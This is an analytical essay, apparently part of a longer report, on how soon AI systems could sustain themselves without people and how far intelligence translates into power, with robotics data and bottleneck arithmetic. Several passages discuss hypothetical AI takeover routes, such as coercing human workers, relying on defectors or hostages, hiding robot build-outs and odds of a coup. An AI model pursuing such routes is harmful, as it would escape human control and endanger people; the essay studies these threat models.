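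Robots reduce the need for workers on site, but they create a need for other workers further up the supply chain. Suppose a million robots each do 5,000 hours of work a year, and people spend 50 hours a year making, shipping and repairing each one. If a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, the robots do the work of 2.5 million people and need 25,000 people to keep them going, a 99% saving in labour. But if those 25,000 people stopped work, the robots would gradually break down and nothing would replace them. To work without human help, the AI would have to automate those jobs too, along with the jobs of everyone who supplies the steel, magnets and chips.

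In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The systems would have to maintain their power plants and data centres just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more power plants and data centres.

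The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If an AI knew how to run a power station but people had never given it the robots to do so, it might not last long without human help.

Self-sufficiency is also harder to achieve than power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work, much as rulers have always depended on farmers. But an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon stop running.

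### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when this could happen. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee is pessimistic because he has reported on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where Starship's wheeled, box-shaped robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee can't think of any major hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins held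 them back.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot with all the relevant abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Extrapolating steady growth in production, as Cotra would like to do, gives a similar estimate. Much of their disagreement is about whether that period has already begun. Cotra points out that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but Lee doesn't think these robots are anywhere near good enough to count.

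### Do robots lack brains or bodies?

Cotra thinks poor control software is the main reason today's humanoid robots are not very useful. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks AI might well be clever enough within 10 years but would still lack adequate bodies.

One way to find out is to have a person control a robot body. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery with remotely controlled machines. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. An intelligent person can evidently do a lot of skilled work with a crude hand. But these cases don't show that such work is fast or cheap, because firms used remote control only where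 a person couldn't be present, and an amputee may have a healthy second hand.

The market for humanoid robots also suggests that inadequate software is a large part of the problem. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) predicts that the first truly commercial uses will involve robots that people steer remotely, in dangerous work or where wages differ greatly between regions. Customers would have little reason to pay for a human operator if software could do the job as well. The firm also lists hardware that wears out too soon among the obstacles, so better software alone wouldn't be enough.

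Software for operating robots is improving quickly, at least in some areas. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) split eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) then tried most of the same tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working by itself except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On four tasks that both teams had finished, such as connecting to the dog's camera, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with it 181, while the model took less than ten.

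The model still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards home, but couldn't steer it there. People using a handheld controller had managed this with some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting each push. The human teams had also failed to write a program that did it, though a colleague with more robotics experience later succeeded. The model was excellent at the work that resembles ordinary programming but poor at continuous physical control. It also didn't have to build the dog, which came ready-made from a manufacturer.

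### Hands and touch

Lee considers the human hand the hardest part of the body to replace. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built household, military and factory robots, makes the case in more detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He writes that the hand's hairless skin has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Most industrial robot hands are either suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for factory work.

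Brooks describes a test from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took four times as long. A robot would be worse off than she was, because she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. But she still lit the match, and a machine that works day and night might be useful even at a quarter of human speed.

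Brooks thinks current methods of training robots will never teach them these tasks, and he told a reader who raised the question of speed that speed was not his point. He argues that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded because engineers already had good ways to capture sounds and pictures and keep the information that matters. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. Tesla and the robot company Figure plan to train their humanoids on videos of people working, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Brooks expects that nobody will deploy humanoids profitably for more than ten years, even ones with minimal dexterity.

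He may be right about humanoids, and Cotra's forecast could still be correct. He disputes the claim that a humanoid robot will soon be able to do any human job without changes to the workplace. Binder expects firms to change the workplace instead, for example by mounting tools on robot arms so that the robots don't need fingers to grip them. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

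Brooks also warns people to keep three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by eight, and the energy in its moving limbs rises at least as much, so a fall that is harmless in a small robot can injure someone in a large one. This danger is a serious obstacle to selling robots for homes and hospitals, but it would hardly matter in a factory with no people in it.

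### Repair and the last one per cent

A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee contrasts it with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. Frequent repairs are an expense for a company, but they could make survival impossible for an AI without human help.

Suppose a robot works for $W$ hours between breakdowns, and each breakdown takes $R$ hours of robot labour to fix, including the labour of making the parts. The share of robot labour left for everything else is

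$$1 - \frac{R}{W}$$

If robots repair one another, and each runs for 5,000 hours before needing 100 hours of repair work, 98% of their labour is left for other work. If each breaks down after 168 hours, or one week of continuous running, only 40% is left. If each repair then takes 200 hours instead of 100, the robots break down faster than they can repair one another. Adding more robots would not help, because each one needs more repair work than it can do.

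Lee's other worry is the small share of work that machines can't do. Firms often find it cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and hire a person to bring it boxes of parts than to buy a robot that can walk. He therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, pay someone to do the rest, and expand the arrangement.

Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because the people whom machines replaced in the other tasks can move to that one. This is a good reply about economic growth, but it doesn't address self-sufficiency. An economy where people do 1% of the work could grow 100-fold and would still stop if the people disappeared.

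### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. The arrow-makers of Tierra del Fuego also relied on this kind of unwritten, or tacit, knowledge.

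Cotra answers that chip-makers will have a financial reason to train AI systems on this work while the experts are still there to learn from. She adds that future systems may be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer depends on whether automation would be profitable. Lee doubts that a chip factory would run much faster without its staff, because he assumes machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and anyone opening a factory elsewhere struggles to find people with the right skills. If expertise is the scarce resource, as Lee suspects, it is both the most profitable thing to automate and the hardest.

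The evidence for Cotra's second answer is weaker. Learning by trial and error requires recognising when an approach has failed, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't recognise when their research approach had. Trials in a chip factory are also slow, because a wafer spends months there.

Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, also objected that chips may be worth automating, but their supply chain includes thousands of obscure components, and nobody may bother to train an AI to make a particular valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. Developers once wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, then trained models on such a broad range of text that the models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing at about the same time. She thinks physical skills will follow a similar pattern. Her comparison holds only if somebody can collect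 physical training data on anything like the scale of the internet's text, and nobody has done so yet.

### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI with poor robots could use human bodies instead. Cotra describes people wearing cameras and earpieces who do unskilled physical work while an AI tells them what to do, so none of them needs to understand chip-making. Lee agrees this would become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people affordably, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI would have to persuade, pay or force them to do the work.

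Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need. Cotra finds it plausible that one with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee first suggests tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether the number is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He thinks it would take so many because the work is spread across many places. Somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the machine there jams, and somebody else has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect the cable.

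As a made-up example, suppose robots do nearly everything at 500,000 mines, substations, ports and cable junctions, but each site needs one person there at all times. Covering every hour of the week takes about four people per site working 40-hour weeks, or about two million people in total, even if each of them does only a few minutes of work a day. Better robots would reduce this number only once they could manage some sites with nobody there.

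Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems. Neither she nor Lee has counted, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls. An AI that needed ten million people would require the cooperation of something like a country, while one that needed a few hundred could rely on a small group of defectors or hostages.

### What robots were doing in late 2026

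Companies are making many more humanoid robots, but estimates differ. Interact Analysis puts production at more than 20,000 in 2025, compared with fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales in 2025 because it left out consumer robots, military robots and any that could not operate autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide totals of 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another, Counterpoint. A Chinese industry group claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its total for the first nine months to more than 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint*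 (2026).

Few of these robots do productive work. Interact Analysis estimates that customers put only about 10% of the 2025 robots to real-world use, mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies or investors' connections. The rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. Carmakers had fewer than 100 in each plant. Most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots serving the public in places such as theme parks and shops. Counterpoint's analyst said that factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept. By comparison, companies installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

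A few cases look more like sustained work. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) reports that the battery-maker CATL has a robot that plugs in connectors with more than 99% accuracy and has completely replaced manual labour at that step. Figure said several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in. Both are much better evidence than a video of a robot folding one shirt. But 200 hours is just over eight days, and if CATL's robot plugged in 1,000 connectors a day at 99% accuracy, it would get ten wrong each day, which someone else would have to find and fix.

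Plugging in connectors is also only one task, and an AI would need to do thousands to be self-sufficient. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its robot model RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings, up from 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that had not been part of its training, and acknowledged that the robot didn't always succeed on the first attempt. Newer models are presumably better. Interact Analysis nevertheless concluded in June 2026 that makers of humanoid robots still couldn't combine autonomy, a wide range of tasks, and enough speed and reliability to repay the cost, a problem it calls an "impossible triangle". It expects large-scale commercial use to begin after 2032.

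Laboratories are further along, because scientists can arrange the equipment to suit the machines. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University reported that Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, had planned chemical reactions and instructed a liquid-handling robot to run them. People still carried the plates between instruments. The same year, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of automated work. Other chemists then argued that the measurements had been misinterpreted and that the lab had made no new compounds. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% by designing more than 36,000 chemical mixtures, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested.

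An AI with access to such a laboratory can learn things from the physical world that it couldn't learn from text. But it would still depend on people to supply the chemicals and repair the machines.

### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Lee says that once production of good robots has started, its growth will be fairly predictable. Suppose that companies make 10,000 humanoids a year, and that this number doubles every $d$ years. The time $t$ it takes to reach 100 million a year, which is slightly more than the world's annual output of motor vehicles, is

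$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000}\right) \approx 13.3\,d$$

With a doubling every year, that is about 13 years. With a doubling every six months, it is about 6.6 years.

The starting number matters much less than the growth rate. If production doubles yearly, starting from 50,000 robots instead of 10,000 saves 2.3 years, and starting from the roughly 2,000 that customers put to real use in 2025 adds 2.3 years. Recent figures are compatible with either of the two growth rates above. Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times the count a year earlier, which is roughly a doubling every six months. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 robots in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030 implies about one doubling a year.

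The calculation doesn't consider whether the robots can do anything useful. It also assumes that suppliers of motors, magnets and batteries can expand equally fast, and that somebody wants to buy each new batch. Demand from research laboratories and theme parks will run out long before 100 million robots, so growth on that scale requires robots whose work is worth what they cost.

It also doesn't account for how long robots last. If production levelled off at 100 million a year, the robot population would reach a billion if each robot lasted ten years, but would never exceed 50 million if each lasted six months.

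Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, "even if they're not amazing", would be a sign that he was wrong. Production has risen rapidly, but Lee had in mind machines cheap and reliable enough to take over a lot of work. A robot that greets visitors at a theme park is only weak evidence that such machines are coming.

### Would robot factories multiply?

The doubling could speed up if robots built the robots. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought called this an "industrial explosion" and expected it to come in three stages. First, AI systems would direct human workers, much as in Cotra's earpiece example. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robot factories. With existing technology, this whole system could copy itself about once a year. Finally, tiny machines would reproduce far faster.

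Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar rate for the second stage in August 2026 by a different method. He started with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore goes into aluminium. He then added the robots and chips that would replace human labour, and calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested its output. In his model, physical output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years when he included construction delays. Today we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, partly because a new factory is useless without new workers, a limit that robots would remove.

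Growth would start slowly because there are so few robots now. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double the first time, and electricity generation takes about four years.

His result holds up well against some objections. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would not slow growth much. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Robots could cost ten times as much as he assumes without much effect on growth. He calculates that a $30,000 robot running around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at half the speed and was under repair half the time, it would still take only 24 weeks.

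The weak point in his calculation is the starting assumption that an AI able to do any remote job as well as a person can therefore also operate machinery. Brooks would deny that the second ability follows from the first, and the beach ball in *Project Fetch* is a small example of why. The tables also record what industries buy, so they omit what a technician in Taiwan knows about a machine. If robots can't acquire that knowledge, nobody can build the economy he describes.

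Forethought's third stage is more speculative. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests biological robots, because fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days and don't depend on worldwide supply chains. Cotra also considers it a serious possibility that a superintelligence would skip ordinary robots and design something partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. No one has built a machine of this kind, so there is no past trend to base a forecast on.

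An AI would also find it hard to do any of this in secret. In Understanding AI, Lee imagines an AI trying to build an army of robots with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would need a permit for each large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. If it built on a remote island instead, it would first need a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention.

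Companies that expect to profit from automation, however, have no reason to hide it. They would apply for the permits themselves, and Binder argues that if one country refused, another would accept. Cotra expects chip-makers and AI companies to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do it. She also expects a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them.

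## What holds back even a much more intelligent agent?

Suppose an AI thinks far better than any person, runs as thousands of cooperative copies, has all the robots it wants and meets no resistance. To learn whether a drug helps mice live longer, it still has to wait for the mice to grow old.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what could go well if people handle AI properly, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists several limits of this kind. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts that it would transform the world within days, or that it would change very little. To work out what it could do, he suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help in each field. An air force that has run out of planes gains little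 by hiring more pilots, and a research project can likewise run short of something other than intelligence.

The outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own speed, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished. The agent may also lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but can't choose between them because accelerator data is so limited, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better without a bigger accelerator. He adds that some systems are too chaotic to predict, that human laws and habits slow many things down, and that nobody can break the laws of physics.

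In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at $\delta$ and doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches $\Delta$. The forecaster can then see ahead for

$$T = \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

days. Measuring everything a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A millionfold improvement adds about 20. An intelligent forecaster could design better instruments, but each extra day would require twice the accuracy of the day before.

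How much laws and institutions limit an AI depends partly on what it wants. Amodei assumes a well-behaved AI would not break the law or hurt people to get a drug approved sooner. A ruthless AI could skip clinical trials, but it would then have to deal with anyone who tried to stop it. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and existing institutions are bigger obstacles than Amodei does.

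Physical law is the only limit on the list that no agent can get around. The forum post *The Power of Intelligence* (not Yudkowsky's essay of the same name) considers a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey physics. No lesser mind can do anything that such a mind cannot. But physics allows abilities well above the human level. Light could circle the Earth in about 0.13 seconds, so its speed would hardly stop an AI from running a worldwide company.

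### Waiting for the slowest step

A bottleneck is a step that limits a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Computer engineers describe its effect with Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the time the work now takes, as a share of the time it used to take. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of it thinking and half of it waiting for test results. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the thinking in half a day, but the project still takes 50.5 days. That is only about twice as fast, and even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need 50 days.

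| Share of the work that gets faster | Speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An agent that already thinks 100 times faster than people gains far more from spending less time waiting than from thinking even faster. The step that slows it down may also be something the AI does badly, since its abilities are uneven.

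Covid-19 vaccines are an extreme case of testing and approval taking longer than design. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December, about 340 days later. A superintelligence that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days. Amodei thinks that about two months should arguably have been enough to approve such vaccines, but that saving would have come from changing how people test and approve them.

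Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, this is possible only if at least 90% of the time now goes on things that AI can accelerate. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10 years. These views seem inconsistent, because both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up.

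Amodei can hold both views because the formula describes a single project, in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a discovery needs three rounds of experiments and each round takes a year. Adding laboratories can't shorten those three years, but a thousand laboratories working on separate problems could make a thousand discoveries in the same time. Amodei thinks many of the most important discoveries, perhaps most, are independent enough for this. The work would still require laboratories and robots to staff them, and those robots are scarce.

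Amodei also has to show that biology is short of ideas, not just experiments. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, which come about once a year, arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei adds that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly and often on modest budgets, which suggests that skill matters more than money or random search.

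These clues are reasonable but weaker than they look. An early success brings a researcher a laboratory, good students and easier funding, so later successes may owe something to the first. CRISPR also looks like an obvious missed opportunity partly because we know how well it worked. In the 1980s it was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, and biologists didn't have time to investigate them all. An AI might have had time to think about each one, but it would still have had to test the promising ideas.

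### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Hanania argues that extra intelligence usually stops helping, for two reasons. Some problems are so easy that anyone above a certain level can solve them. Once a person understands what 5 × 5 means, being smarter doesn't help them understand it better. Other problems are so hard that nobody makes much progress. Asked how America could bring democracy to China, Hanania thinks, a person with an IQ of 120 would give a more sensible answer than a person with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He suspects that most problems are one of these two kinds, and that we overlook this because we are obsessed with the narrow range of things that some people can do and others can't.

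Even if he is right about most problems, power may depend on a few unusual ones. In 1930 nobody knew how to release the energy in an atomic nucleus on a large scale. That would have been a single entry in a survey of all the world's problems, but by 1945 the United States had solved it and could destroy a city with one bomb.

The category of problems too hard for anyone also mixes the impossible with the merely difficult. Hanania's example of a hopeless goal is making Xi Jinping resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs, and that probably is hopeless. But making steel would look just as hopeless to a chimpanzee, and we can't easily tell which of the things no human can do would also defeat a much more intelligent agent.

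In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk that draws on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan offers a more useful way to sort tasks, by what limits people at each one. People play chess worse than machines because they can't calculate enough moves, so more computing power gives a machine a huge lead. In writing, he thinks the limit is intrinsic to the task, which would leave little room to improve on the best human writers. In medical research, the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet. He concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess."

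In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits performance on both tasks and that people are already close to that limit. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, because an AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did. But each participant had at most £1 at stake, so this was a very mild test of whether people would act against their interests.

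Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather discuss power than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and point out that technology has given people a great deal of it while their brains stayed much the same. They expect this to continue, with AI as one more tool. An AI that competed with people would then face people who also had AI. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory similarly argues that people in a struggle with an AI could use every tool they have, which the rules of chess don't allow.

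This is a good objection to comparing a future AI with people as they are now. How much protection the team offers depends on what the people add to it. If a person has to check work that the AI could otherwise finish instantly, and the checking takes a tenth as long as the whole job used to take, the team can never be more than ten times as fast as before. A similar AI that doesn't wait for anyone's approval doesn't have this limit, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to drop the check.

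*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay, holds that many of the limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it. Kapoor similarly argued, in a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, that even a capable AI system needs human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world. Institutions can make those choices badly. Unlike natural limits such as the speed at which cells divide, the speed limits people impose on AI last only as long as people enforce them.

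### Forty-five per cent or forty-eight?

In *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a sceptical LessWrong contributor gives a numerical example of how hard problems could leave little room for skill. When information is missing, an AI's vastly greater intelligence might lead it to choose an action with a 48% chance of success instead of one with a 45% chance. The contributor suspects that most important decisions are like this.

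An edge of three percentage points hardly shows on a single decision. If an AI and a person face separate decisions with these odds, the AI succeeds and the person fails about 26% of the time, and the reverse happens about 23% of the time. The rest of the time, both succeed or both fail.

Now suppose that each of them makes 1,000 independent decisions. The AI can expect 480 successes and the person 450. Luck will move the gap of 30 up or down, with a standard deviation of

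$$\sqrt{1000 \times (0.48 \times 0.52 + 0.45 \times 0.55)} \approx 22.3$$

The gap is larger than the typical effect of luck, and the AI gets more decisions right about 91% of the time. That chance would be about 64% with 100 decisions and above 99.99% with 10,000.

Casinos make money from an edge about this small. At European roulette, a customer who bets on red wins 18 times in 37, or 48.6% of the time, and the casino wins the other 51.4%. One spin could easily go either way, but the casino takes so many bets that it hardly ever has a losing year at roulette.

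A small edge adds up like this only if the decisions are independent and repeatable. They are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another, and repeatable if the agent can try again on similar terms after a failure. Small loans, advertisements and short-term trades come fairly close to meeting both conditions, at least in normal times. An AI that made millions of such decisions could become rich from an advantage too small for any customer to notice.

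Decisions are often less independent than they seem. Imagine that all of an AI's 1,000 loans rely partly on one forecast of the economy, and that this gives their results a correlation $\rho$ of 0.05 with one another. They then carry only as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 0.05} \approx 20$$

independent loans. If a human lender had the same problem with a different forecast, the AI would come out ahead only about 57% of the time, down from 91%. Copies of one model are especially exposed to this, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

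A casino can rely on a small edge at roulette because it plays many times, but a general whose coup fails doesn't usually get many more attempts. Plans to seize power also tend to need several steps to succeed in a row. Suppose a plan has five steps, and a person has a 45% chance of succeeding at each one if the earlier steps worked. The whole plan then has a 1.8% chance of success. If an AI has a 48% chance at each step, its overall chance is 2.5%. The AI is nearly 40% more likely to succeed than the person, but both chances are so low that either would be foolish to try.

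If the contributor's numbers were typical, an AI would have a large advantage in lending and almost none in a coup. But the numbers are a guess, and nobody has measured how much better a far more intelligent agent would do in politics or business. The numbers also apply only if the agent has to choose among the actions already being considered. A better strategist might find an action the person had not thought of, or decide not to gamble at such odds.

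### Controlling what one can't predict

Hanania has a further reason to doubt that an AI could plan its way to power. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because a simulated game of chess is the same as a real one. No simulation of world politics is nearly as good. He adds that social complexity grows faster than the number of people, as the number of pairs in a group does. An AI would have to check its model of the world against reality, and he thinks it could do that only if it already controlled the world.

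That last step is too strong. A company can test an advertisement on 1,000 people without controlling the economy, then use what it learns on the next million. An AI could test small parts of its model in the same way. Some things would still be hard to test, such as how an army would respond to an order it had never received before.

An agent can also control many systems that it can't predict. Nobody can tell which way a broomstick balanced upright on a table will fall. But most people can learn to keep one upright on their palm by watching it tilt and moving their hand. They correct each small error before it grows, so they don't need to know where the stick will be in ten seconds.

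Regular correction also works in the earlier example of a forecast whose error doubles every day. Left alone for ten days, an error of $\delta$ grows to 1,024$\delta$, which ruins the forecast. But if someone can observe the system every day and push it back to within $\delta$ of where they want it, the error never exceeds 2$\delta$.

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. Amodei's example of a chaotic system is the three-body problem, in which three objects move under one another's gravity. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to redirect a spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with small, well-timed burns of its remaining fuel and several passes by the Moon. It reached the comet in 1985. The engineers needed accurate predictions for each stage of the journey, but they could correct the course as they went.

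To control something by feedback, an agent has to see what is happening, respond before the error grows too large, and have some means of correcting it. An AI with no authority over a government may lack that means, however well it understands the situation. Rivals are also harder to control than broomsticks, because they can hide what they are doing and change their plans when they notice someone steering them.

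A related objection is that the world offers too many possibilities for any mind to evaluate. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision without going through all of them. With 300 yes-or-no facts that all interact, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. He thinks this rules out the common scenario in which an AI pursues one arbitrary goal with unlimited cunning and seeks power to achieve it.

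The arithmetic is right, but it rules out only perfect calculation. Chess also has far more possible games than any computer could examine, yet programs beat every human by ignoring nearly all of them and judging the rest approximately. People also face too many possibilities to examine in daily life and still run companies, so the frame problem doesn't show that an AI couldn't run them better.

Heylighen accepts that current language models can focus on what is relevant, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. His argument therefore allows for a very capable AI, and is more about the goals AI systems will have than about how much they could do. He also cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, not maximising a single score. A person balancing a broomstick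 does roughly that, without having to list every way it could fall.

### Going around a bottleneck

A bottleneck delays only the plans that depend on it. An AI that wanted money would not have to wait ten years for a drug trial if it could sell software next month. Similarly, when Hanania pictured an AI manipulating one politician after another, one of his readers replied that an AI with new technology could take control by brute force. But some goals leave no way around the bottleneck. Anyone who wants to show that a drug slows Alzheimer's disease eventually has to give it to people who have the disease or are likely to get it.

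An agent may still be able to change the slow step. Amodei expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first but to find more ways around the obstacles over time. For example, researchers might learn to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals, or build instruments that supply the missing data. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and small benefits are hard to detect.

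A better drug designer could make trials faster to recruit for and less expensive without changing any rules, because a stronger drug can be tested on fewer patients. A standard rule of thumb in statistics is that researchers need about $16/d^2$ patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit, where $d$ is the benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A weak drug with $d$ = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with $d$ = 0.8 needs about 25. However, patients would still take as long as before to get better, and a small trial could miss a rare side effect.

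Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* think Amodei gives the obstacles too much weight. One doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of his bottlenecks. That is a good reason not to treat the bottlenecks as permanent, but it isn't evidence that a way exists. Another argues that humanlike robots could make real-life experiments at least ten times faster than having people do them. This is plausible when the manual work is the slow part. But if an experiment takes one day of handling and four days of waiting for cells to grow, robots that do the handling ten times faster make the whole experiment only about 1.2 times faster.

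Changing a process can also take far longer than inventing the technology that makes the change worthwhile. Narayanan gives the example of factory electrification. Owners who simply replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. An AI might think of the new layout in an afternoon, but someone would still have to move the machines, and the factory might lose money in the meantime.

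### More code than finished software

AI can speed up one kind of work much more than it increases finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The bottleneck formula can reproduce a gap of this size. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster and releases become 1.3 times as frequent, coding must make up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. But that 180% increase in coding is the highest figure, not the average, so coding's true share could be larger. Coding activity is also an imperfect measure of progress, because an AI can write more code than a job requires.

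The downloads suggest a different bottleneck, which is users' limited time and attention. A new program competes for both with all the programs users already have. Faster programmers won't get much more of either unless they make something people want more.

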